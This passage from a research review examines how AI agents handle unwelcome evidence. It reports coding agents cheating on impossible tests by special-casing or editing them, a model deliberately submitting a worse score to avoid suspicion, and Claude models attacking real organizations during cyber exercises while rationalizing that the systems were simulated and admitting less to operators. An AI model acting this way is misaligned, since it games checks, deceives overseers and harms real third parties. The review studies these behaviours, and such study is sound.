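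In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on, and some models went on to rewrite their own reward function without being trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) considers this weak evidence, because the training was artificial and the models tampered in less than 1 percent of trials. Harmlessness training did not eliminate the behavior, though.

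Later researchers tested models that nobody had trained to cheat for the experiment. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. A program that follows the description can't pass, so any agent that passes has cheated. The researchers instructed agents not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

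GPT-5, then one of the strongest models, cheated on 76 percent of tasks based on real repairs to large programs when one expected answer was wrong. On short programming puzzles with the same kind of change, it cheated on 2.9 percent. Zhong and colleagues found four methods:

- editing the tests
- redefining what counts as equal
- counting how often a test calls the function, in order to give different answers to the same question
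- special-casing, which means adding a line for the faulty example, such as "if the number is 7, answer no"

When the tests for the large programs contradicted each other, Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

When told simply to follow the description and pass all the tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85 percent of the puzzles with contradictory tests. The strict instructions reduced the rates to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3. The higher rates are poor evidence of a wish to mislead anyone, because an agent told to pass every test could reasonably think that the user cared more about the tests than the description, but cheating is harder to excuse when the agent was told to stop.

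Cheating also fell when Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for a human and quit. GPT-5's rate on the large programs with contradictory tests dropped from 54 to 9 percent, although Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from special-casing their inputs. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks honestly.

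*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested newer models on the impossible puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 (21.7 percent), Claude Opus 5.5 on 2.8 percent and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.7 percent. These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Zhong and colleagues, because the instructions and tools differed. Every cheat was a special case, and no model left an edited test behind. The cheats all occurred on puzzles with one wrong answer, where Sonnet's rate was 43 percent. No model passed a puzzle with contradictory tests, which a single special case can't satisfy.

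In 16 of 55 cheats, the agent wrote the special case before running any test, so cheating didn't always follow failed honest attempts. A long series of failures didn't make cheating more likely either. The agents seem to have read the test, noticed the faulty line and written code to fit it.

Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and repeated 60 of the puzzles:

| Added sentence | Puzzles on which Sonnet cheated, of 60 |
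|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

The most effective sentence didn't mention an observer, so fear of getting caught can't easily explain the whole effect. In a session that Sonnet knew was being recorded, Ghosh also offered it a second workspace, which he falsely described as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 puzzles, compared with 6 in an ordinary recorded session, and wrote none of the four cheats in the second workspace. This is evidence against the idea that Sonnet cheats whenever it thinks nobody is looking. Ghosh can't say whether the sentences worked by reminding Sonnet of a rule or by making it expect a check.

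Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was trying to influence how an assessor would interpret its score, without altering the test itself.

### Studies that found little tampering

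Impossible tasks show what agents do when honest work can't succeed, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) had four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) add features to small programs. The agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as expected, since the tasks asked for new tests. Dhuri screened every step for three signs of tampering: removed assertions, markers that skip a test, and cases where the agent's version passed its tests but failed the original ones.

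The screen flagged 45 steps, where agents had removed 101 assertions in total. It found no skip markers, and no case where the agent's tests passed while the original tests failed, which should have happened at least sometimes if agents were removing assertions to hide failures. An agent may need to remove an assertion when a new feature changes what the program should do. However, the agents had little reason to cheat, since without any added rules they passed an average of 98 percent of the hidden tests that Dhuri used to check their work.

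In *EvilGenie* (2025), all three commercial coding agents cheated even on some solvable, clearly worded problems. Each cheated far more often on ambiguous problems, though the study had only nine of these. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, cheating became less common over time.

Counts of tampering also depend on what researchers include. In one example from *The Verification Horizon*, an agent had been told that it didn't have to modify the tests, and it created and ran a separate test file. The study classes this as tampering, but if the agent only wanted to learn whether its repair worked, it was making an honest measurement.

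The same difficulty arises in three of Sonnet's runs in Ghosh's experiments, where Sonnet disabled the impossible assertion, ran the tests and restored the assertion in its next step. It may have been trying out a cheat, or it may have been making a useful check that everything else worked. Only one of the three runs ended in a cheat.

### What an agent will later believe

An agent that special-cases a test or edits an assertion can still know that its program is wrong. To mislead itself, it would have to alter something it will rely on later. An agent on a long job might keep notes and lose access to the earlier conversation. If it wrote in those notes that a failed test had passed, it could later read the entry and believe it, like the official who planted a false diary. A false note written carelessly would be an error rather than evidence management.

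The nearest experiment is a small trial in which Ghosh let Sonnet edit the transcript of its own session. Sonnet never did so in 40 runs, which puts the true rate below about 9 percent with 95 percent confidence. In half of the runs, Ghosh notified Sonnet that a reviewer would read the transcript and gave the file's name, but Sonnet never opened the folder that held it. Ghosh concludes that Sonnet didn't look for the opportunity, rather than that it found the opportunity and declined. The trial also can't show whether an agent would falsify a record to change its own later beliefs, because the transcript was evidence for a reviewer and Sonnet didn't need to consult it to continue its work.

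## Whether AI agents look for unwelcome evidence

An AI agent can avoid an unwelcome test result by not running the test, which is easier than tampering with the result and leaves nothing false in the record. Skipping a test may be willful ignorance, but an agent may also skip one because it would take too many resources or because the agent hasn't noticed that it would be useful.

### Paying to see a safety report

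*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) gave four models a choice inspired by research on human information avoidance, including the dictator game. In one scenario, the model plays a clinical director about to launch an AI system for emergency triage. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed launch loses 150, and canceling earns nothing. Before launching, the model can inspect a safety report or skip it.

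The 900 scenarios cover five fields, from drug discovery to financial fraud. The evidence is a report the agent is offered, a report that may exist in the files, or a collection of old project records. The scenarios vary in the chance that looking at the evidence reveals a problem (10, 40 or 70 percent) and in how serious such problems usually are. The penalty for looking is either 0, 10, 30 or 60 points or the risk of a review that cancels the project.

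Each model faced each scenario five times. When offered a report, OpenAI's o3 looked at it 48 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 68 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 96 percent.

Skipping is often the right choice at these prices. Suppose that every problem would make the launch fail, and that the model cancels if it finds one. If the chance of a problem is p and looking costs c, then launching blind earns 100(1 − p) − 150p on average, and looking first earns 100(1 − p) − c. Looking is therefore better by

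150p − c

points. The information is worth 15 points when p is 10 percent and 105 when it is 70 percent, so a thrifty agent would pay 60 points in the second case but not in the first. (The prompts don't state how often a problem causes a failure. If it happens less often, looking is worth less.)

The models looked less often as the price rose. When past problems had been negligible, o3 looked only 15 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent when they had been serious. That makes sense, because a negligible problem wouldn't stop the launch. But raising the chance of a problem from 10 to 70 percent made o3, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet look only 13 to 21 percentage points more often, even though by the formula that change should matter more than any of the prices. The models nearly always explained their choices by weighing costs against benefits, but they can't have weighed them very carefully.

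### The price of looking and the duty to act

People may avoid evidence because of what they would have to do about it. Tafveez tested whether models do the same in 50 scenarios, varying what the model had to give up to look separately from what it had to do about its findings. In some prompts, the model could use whatever it found as it thought best. In others, it had to fix any problem before launch, and in some of these it was also told that this might delay or cancel the project.

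| Model | Free, no duty | 60 points, no duty | Free, duty with possible delay or cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| o3 | 100% | 18% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32% | 90% |

When the prompt kept the duty but dropped the warning, o3 looked 86 percent of the time and Sonnet 96 percent.

These results suggest that willful ignorance was not the main reason the models skipped evidence. Evidence of a serious flaw makes a launch hard to justify even without a duty to fix the flaw. Yet no model turned down free evidence when there was no such duty, whereas 40 percent of people did in the dictator game. The duty alone had little effect on any model, while the price had a large effect on all of them.

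The duty even made two models look more often when looking carried a 60-point penalty. GPT-5.5's rate of looking rose from 33 to 47 percent and Opus's from 72 to 92 percent, and adding the warning raised both a little further. The duty would have given an agent that wanted to stay ignorant more reason not to look. Tafveez suggests that the language of duty may have made looking seem like standard procedure instead of an option.

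The case of o3 is less clear. Tafveez attributes its drop to 40 percent to the threat to its points, since the duty without the threat had a much smaller effect. But a payoff motive does not rule out willful ignorance. A manager who leaves an audit unopened because it might cancel a launch is a textbook case, and that manager is also protecting a payoff. When Tafveez removed the duty from a selection of scenarios that o3 had skipped, o3 reversed its choice in 64 percent of them. GPT-5.5 reversed its choice in none of 23 such scenarios, and Sonnet in 8 percent. But when the main benchmark included a warning that asking for the evidence could trigger a review and cancel the project, o3 looked more often than it did at a high price. Its choices seem to depend on the wording as well as the threat.

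The design may also have made avoidance less likely. Each scenario was a single exchange that named the evidence, listed the payoffs and required the model to answer "inspect" or "skip". Exley and Kessler found that people avoid information much less when they have to say whether they want it. An agent in the middle of a long job usually isn't asked whether it wants to look at the evidence, so it has to think of looking on its own.

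The models' explanations are weak evidence about their motives. Gemini 3.6 Flash sorted the explanations into categories and never classed a decision to skip as willful ignorance. Two people who coded a sample of 90 explanations agreed with it more than 92 percent of the time. However, an explanation counted as willful ignorance only if it openly treated not knowing as an advantage. A model, like a person, could skip information to avoid bad news but cite the price, and the decision would then have been classed as saving money.

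Tafveez also found that the models' explanations leave out things that affect their decisions. In scenarios chosen because the models seemed sensitive to presentation, describing the evidence as a report instead of background records led the models to inspect it in 48 to 80 percent of the cases where they had skipped it. Depending on the model, only 20 to 68 percent of the new explanations mentioned the change in description.

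### Evidence that agents find and don't use

The simplest alternative to avoidance is inattention. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) measured inattention by putting complete solutions into the working environments of three sets of tasks. In two of them, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's own folder. In the third, AppWorld, which consists of everyday jobs such as managing email, the help text listed a command that would return the solution.

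The agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Z.AI's GLM-4.7 and a specially trained version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning:

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (work in a command line) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

Engländer and colleagues checked whether agents left the solution alone because they suspected a trap. They had a model read what gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote in the three turns after each sighting, and it found no run where this happened. In the Terminal-Bench runs where gpt-oss-120b left the solution unused, it never mentioned the solution in half, mentioned it without planning to look at it in 45 percent, and said it preferred its own approach in 5 percent. On the software repairs, both models did not mention the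 solution in more than 96 percent of the runs where they did not use it.

The researchers then asked gpt-oss-120b, as soon as it saw the file, whether anything it had observed might be relevant. It opened or used the file in 53 percent of runs, up from 37 percent. When instructed to find and run the file, it did so 95 percent of the time. So the agent could use the solution, and some of its failures to use it came from not stopping to consider it. But the instruction also made running the file legitimate, so an agent that had silently regarded the file as cheating would respond the same way. The agent's written reasoning might not reveal this, because it may not include everything that influences the agent.

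The solution was good news, so these agents had no obvious reason to avoid it. If agents regularly pass over information that would finish their work, an agent that passes over a warning may be doing the same thing rather than avoiding bad news.

Similar doubts apply to the best-known figures on AI research agents. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight fields, from simulating molecules to working out which ions are in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labeled the steps of their reasoning. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the analysis covered 619 tasks. The agent ignored a result at least once in 68 percent of them, made a claim it hadn't tested in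 53 percent, and revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26 percent.

An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, so the last figure doesn't mean that agents clung to mistakes in the other 74 percent. Agents also ignored results more often in routine procedures (82 percent) than in tasks where they had to form and test hypotheses (60 percent). One would expect the opposite if they were ignoring results to protect a favorite hypothesis.

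An agent may also ignore data because it thinks it already knows the answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents questions about single-cell biology. Claude agents answered 95 percent correctly with the data and 83 percent without any. In one run, the researchers had deleted the correct gene from the data. The agent noticed it was missing but still gave it as the answer. Only 41 percent of the Claude agents' answers were correct and also changed appropriately when the researchers removed or reversed the evidence. On ten tasks, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58 to 93 percent. So the agents could read the data, but they often relied on what they remembered about a gene instead.

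Some agents look for unwelcome evidence, but too late. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One version of each task was fine to carry out, and the other contained a reason to stop. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs. When asked to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one, some agents canceled first, then found that there was no suitable seat and told the user so. These agents did the steps in the wrong order, but they probably weren't trying to avoid bad news, since they went on to find it and report it.

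### Searching for what one already believes

An agent can also avoid unwelcome evidence by searching only where it expects agreement. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) claims that search agents mostly query for what they already believe. The study gave agents hard questions and a fixed library in which the documents supporting each answer were already marked, then traced where the key information in each query first appeared. More than half of the queries came from the agent's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved, and the share passed 60 percent in later rounds. When agents did retrieve a supporting document, they used it within three rounds less than a third of the time.

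A query that starts from a guess isn't necessarily biased. A doctor who suspects pneumonia orders a chest X-ray, which can prove her wrong. Another of the study's experiments suggests that agents don't always hold on to their guesses. Six models answering from memory alone got an average of 26 percent of questions right at least once in four tries. When they could search a library with all the supporting documents removed, the figure fell to 6 percent. The agents seem to have given up correct answers that they couldn't confirm, or followed misleading documents instead. The instructions may explain part of the fall, since the memory test told models to make their best guess if they were unsure.

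The researchers also wrote 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2 percent. With search, 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 28 and 43 percent. Those scores were 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older benchmark, although people solved about 30 percent of the questions on both. The BrowseComp scores therefore depended heavily on what the models already knew.

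Psychologists have studied confirmatory search since 1960 with a number game invented by Peter Wason. A player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that fit a hidden rule, and proposes other triples to find out whether they fit too. Suppose she guesses that the rule is "even numbers in increasing order". She can propose 8, 10, 12, which fits her guess, or 1, 2, 3, which doesn't. If the real rule is "any numbers in increasing order", both triples fit, but only the second shows her that her guess is wrong.

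Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, ran a version of this game with older models such as GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All mostly proposed triples that fit their guess. Gemini proposed about two triples that didn't fit its guess for every three that did, and found the rule in 73 percent of games. Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on proposed one that didn't fit for every seven that did, and found the rule in 41 percent. Among the models that reasoned before answering, prompts to consider opposites or a complementary rule raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent.

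Testing triples that fit the guess can be a sensible strategy. If the real rule is narrower than the guess, one of these triples can break the rule and so refute the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this, but most of their rules were broad, so testing this way slowed the models down. The models gained nothing from staying wrong, so this looks like a poor search method rather than an attempt to protect a belief.

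The most detailed study so far is Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They built small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 documents, so that no model could know the answers in advance. An agent might have to find out who wrote a certain book of tables. In some runs, the user also named the wrong person as a possible answer and asked the agent to check. Xiao and Yu recorded whether a document supporting the right answer appeared in the search results, whether the agent opened it, and whether the final answer was correct. The table gives the effect of the wrong suggestion in percentage points:

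| Model | Fall in correct answers | Fall in runs where the opposing document appeared | Fall in runs where the agent opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The suggestion had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

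The two GPT models rarely opened the opposing document. Luna's queries tended to repeat the suggested name, and because the search tool matched words, it returned more pages that supported the wrong answer. Luna may have phrased its queries this way out of habit rather than from a preference for agreement. In the 66 runs where Sol opened an opposing document, it never adopted the wrong answer.

Qwen3-Next comes closest to avoiding evidence it could easily have read. The opposing document usually appeared in its results, with a title and a short extract, but the model opened it much less often with the suggestion than without it. When Xiao and Yu added an instruction to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis, it opened opposing documents 22.5 points more often and its accuracy rose by 23 points. The same instruction made MiniMax M2.5 open more opposing documents but answer less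 accurately, so getting an agent to read opposing evidence doesn't guarantee a better answer.

The results also don't show that agents were protecting their own beliefs. When agents had to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent, which suggests that trust in the user explains part of the damage. In a separate experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten steps of work that had made no progress. Most models became less likely to change direction, but describing the work as the agent's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference.

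### Telling thrift, inattention and avoidance apart

A researcher can tell from a log of tool calls that an agent didn't open a file, but has to run the agent again with something changed to find out why. If the agent skipped the file to save resources, it will look once looking is free or the stakes are high enough. Most of the skips in Tafveez's benchmark fit this pattern, since making the evidence free reversed 91 to 100 percent of those selected for the test. If the agent was inattentive, a neutral reminder should help, and it should overlook welcome evidence about as often as unwelcome evidence. Many of the unused solutions fit this second pattern.

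Skipping evidence counts as avoidance only when looking is free and the agent has clearly noticed that it can look. An agent that avoids evidence should skip a check more often when it expects bad news, or when bad news would restrict what it can do. But bad news can also make a check more useful, and reading a record can sometimes close off a good option, so researchers have to hold the usefulness of the check constant. None of these studies does that fully. The strongest candidate for avoidance is o3, which skipped free evidence 60 percent of the time when a finding might have led to its project being canceled.

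That result may not carry over to newer models, because o3 dates from 2025 and the other three models in Tafveez's benchmark didn't share its behavior. The studies by Engländer and colleagues, Ríos-García and colleagues and Jhaveri and colleagues mainly cover models from 2024 and 2025. *LiveBrowseComp* and *AGENTABSTAIN* extend to models from the first half of 2026. Xiao and Yu tested more recent models and found that the wrong suggestion had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5 and a large effect on GPT-5.6. They also tried Claude Fable 5, but too many of its responses were missing to measure the effect.

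## How AI agents interpret evidence against their plan

An agent that has read an unwelcome result can still explain it away, as the patient does when she blames a high blood pressure reading on nerves. This is biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing what one is doing. The most detailed study of it in AI agents began with an accident in which several of Anthropic's models attacked real organizations during security tests while treating them as part of the exercise.

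### Test sessions that reached real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. Each occurred during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret text. The model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. It was not told which systems were off limits.

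- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, copied its users' data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It broke into another organization's system while looking for a replacement, and stopped after recognizing a real company's name.
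- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to abandon the task. The command for doing so didn't work, and the model went on to break into an outside system.

Anthropic first described these events on July 30, before it found the Opus 4.6 case. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). The models had been told they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones. The company also found it encouraging that its most recent model, the research model, had stopped on its own.

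A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* still blamed poor operational security, but added "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions. The September assessment explains the change. In July the company had relied on what the models said they believed, and it now thinks its claims were too strong for that evidence. It had since checked the models' statements in other ways, including resampling, which means re-running a model from a chosen point in a recorded session, often after editing the evidence it sees. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from the point where the research model had decided to stop, the model backed off in only 5.5 percent of runs, so its original decision looks like luck.

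The assessment identifies two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. A reckless model keeps working on its task even when this could cause harm, and it may do so despite assessing the danger correctly. Only biased reasoning is a form of evidence management, so it matters which of the two each experiment detects.

### The same evidence inside and outside the session

Early in its session, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognize the organizations vouching for the security of its connections. Those organizations were genuine. It also took the systems' clocks showing 2026 as evidence of a simulation, but 2026 was the correct year. When security companies' scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

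To test whether the model could have judged the evidence correctly, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output on its own. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to come from real systems. In the session, the model clearly described the evidence as real for 1 percent of its actions, described it as part of the simulation for 72 percent, and didn't address the question for the other 27 percent. Those unaddressed cases don't explain the difference, because the model called the evidence real in less than 2 percent of the actions where it took a view.

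The research model had debated at length whether the internet was real. Separate copies of the model classed 66 percent of the evidence from that debate as signs of a real system. The model itself had classed 31 percent that way, 38 percent as signs of a simulation and 24 percent as ambiguous. Some of the evidence did look artificial, such as implausibly fast replies. In replays of the debate, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time.

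### What a model in a supposed simulation should conclude

These comparisons don't prove bias by themselves, because the models in the sessions knew something that the isolated copies didn't. Suppose a model in a session trusts its instructions and puts the chance that the internet is real at 1 percent, while an isolated copy puts it at 50 percent. Both then see a security certificate that is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, the copy moves to 91 percent and the model in the session to 9 percent. The copy would call the internet real and the model in the session would call it simulated, although both gave the certificate the same weight.

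Three signs of that strength would also bring the model in the session to 91 percent if they were independent, but they weren't. Designers who fake one certificate convincingly will probably fake the others too, and Anthropic pointed out in July that such exercises commonly include realistic details. A careful model could therefore have remained doubtful for a long time. Becoming certain would be harder to defend, as would counting a correct date as proof that the scene was staged.

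The objection doesn't apply to comparisons between models, or between moments, under the same instructions. Anthropic gave nine of its models the recorded sessions, cut off just before the decisive step. Given Mythos 5's session, Mythos 5.1 said in about 65 percent of its answers that the systems were real, while Mythos 5 said so in at most about 22 percent. On the next turn, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The instructions therefore didn't prevent models from reaching the right conclusion or from stopping. However, a model may doubt another model's session more easily than its own, so these figures may exaggerate how much better the others would have done in Mythos 5's place.

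The change in Mythos 5's answers during the session is stronger evidence. Anthropic paused the recording at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. Within about 200 more actions, the figure had dropped to about 15 percent, and it was near zero when the package was published. Signs of a real internet should raise the probability a model gives to affecting real systems, whatever that probability was at the start. If the isolated copies overrated those signs and they were actually uninformative, the probability should have stayed level, so neither case explains why it fell.

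The model also changed its estimates when it had to justify itself. In some answers it admitted a small risk of real harm, such as 10 percent, and Anthropic then asked why it was continuing despite that risk. In 56 percent of these cases the model took back the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated, and in 7 percent it stopped or scaled back. In one exchange it lowered its estimate from 5 percent to between 1 and 2 percent, calling the earlier figure a "lazy hedge", though it had learned nothing new about the internet between the two answers. A neutral follow-up question would help show how much of the change came from having to justify itself rather than from being asked again.

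Two smaller effects were in the same direction. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers it thought were private, compared with 13 percent of ordinary ones. This suggests that it admitted less to its operators than it would in private, which is different from misreading the evidence. It also acknowledged harm slightly less often just after a dangerous action than after a safe one (13 versus 17 percent), but that difference is too small to be strong evidence.

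The research model acknowledged its bias more readily. When Anthropic suggested that it had explained away signs that the internet was real, it agreed at least partly every time and changed its conclusion in 28 percent of answers. But the question was leading, and a model that tends to agree with its user might have agreed anyway.

### Signs, statements and reminders

If Mythos 5 continued only because it thought the internet was simulated, stronger evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Anthropic edited the session to make the systems look more real, for example by adding certificate details. With these edits, the share of runs in which the model wrote, just before committing to the package, that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. It went ahead in about 45 percent of runs with or without the edits. In one run it wrote that the repository looked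 real, "or a very complete simulation", and that it was "proceeding regardless".

The objection about the instructions doesn't apply to this result, because the result concerns what the model did after it had acknowledged the possibility. But it is more evidence of recklessness than of bias, since an agent that doesn't care whether the internet is real has no reason to slant its answer. In five places in the original session, the model had similarly remarked that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real.

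A plain statement worked better. When Anthropic added one line to a tool output saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of runs it searched for a simulated place to publish it. Whether the target was real therefore made some difference to the model's behavior, but a little doubt seems to have been enough for it to continue, as with some players of the dictator game.

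Reminders quickly became less effective. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, shortly before points where the model had taken harmful actions. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when the message came immediately before its next step, 55 percent when one turn of its own work came in between, 45 percent after two turns, and 40 percent after three. It never stopped without a reminder. The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern.

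Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model stays on a course mainly because it is already on it. This agrees with what Xiao and Yu found after unproductive work. But the message was also further back in the text each time, and a model might give it less attention for that reason alone. Replacing the model's own work with unrelated material would separate the two explanations.

The research model could also be held back by giving it a way out.

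Anthropic added an instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and the model then always gave up within four turns of losing its target. When Anthropic instead replayed the model's debate with only unambiguous signs that the internet was real, the model never attacked the systems it had found, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated. Both results suggest that the model interpreted the evidence conveniently because it had a task to finish and no way to quit.

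Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked, it said 89 percent of the time that its target was a real company, but 75 percent of the time it also said that it had permission to enter the system, so evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of runs in which it touched the system from 69 to 23 percent, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model admitted every time that nobody had. In replays it raised the question itself only 1.5 percent of the time, so it seems to have neglected the evidence about permission more than it distorted it.

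### Looking for doubts inside the model

Anthropic also checked Mythos 5's internal activity for signs that the model doubted its own statements. One tool turns this activity into a paragraph of description. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called its environment simulated (19 percent), the description referred to something as real. Another tool measures how closely the activity resembles what usually precedes a given word. Activity associated with words such as "probably" appeared at 11.6 percent of text positions where the model was calling the environment simulated, slightly more than the 8.2 percent in a comparison sample.

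These results are weak because the first tool can produce false descriptions and the second gives scores only for single words. The descriptions also mentioned rationalization in 4 percent of the model's answers to follow-up questions, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But that phrase fits any model that is writing out its reasons for continuing, whether or not it believes them. Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive on their own.

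The model's written reasoning can also mislead an assessor. A monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50 percent when Anthropic removed the reasoning from the record. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything, so misleading the monitor was probably a side effect of the bias.

### An incident without a promised simulation

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in September to investigate the four incidents independently, but it had published no findings by early December 2026. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but this review is no substitute for the investigation because it was based only on Anthropic's August risk report and Anthropic could veto its publication.

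The best outside evidence comes from another incident, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and Mythos 5 exceeded the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get harmful code into the software project of a programmer who wasn't involved in the tests.

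*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) includes the system prompt from this test. The prompt describes the task as a capture-the-flag competition, without describing anything as simulated or offline. Like any contestant, the model had some reason to expect targets set up for the competition, but it had much less reason than in Anthropic's tests to dismiss signs that a person was real.

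In long sessions like this one, a summary periodically replaces the full record of the agent's work. In this case, the summary described real people as "personas". After that, the agent could read its earlier conclusion as established fact, though the wording alone isn't enough to establish a motive.

Järviniemi and colleagues replaced the misleading words and then added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the programmer's account had existed long before the exercise and that an attack would affect real people. They let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tool results, so it could do no harm. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, although it usually said, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section forbidding the attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 runs.

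Anthropic's single line about a live host had completely stopped the original plan. The difference may come from timing, since the model saw that line just before its next step but had read the clarifications in a summary up to 50 turns earlier. In Anthropic's experiment, the effect of the reminders faded in three turns.

The researchers also collected 15 types of bad argument that models gave for thinking the programmer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the programmer's project, though many human programmers keep such files. In 17 percent, it argued that a real exercise would never authorize an attack on an outsider, so the programmer couldn't be an outsider. This argument is circular because it assumes the attack was part of the exercise.

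All 15 arguments favored the conclusion that let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as a sign of biased reasoning, which they call motivated reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the programmer was real, and bad arguments are easier to find for a false conclusion than for a true one. Their comparison with other models is stronger evidence. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

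The trend over time is again better evidence. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 more often said that the programmer was simulated. Another model, Opus 5, reviewed the tool results from those 25 runs without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning. It judged that the results counted against a link between the programmer and the exercise in 18 runs, were neutral in six and supported a link in one. The decline that Anthropic found therefore also appears in a task whose instructions never promised a simulation.

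Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the programmer was real, just three models still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Newer models and their training

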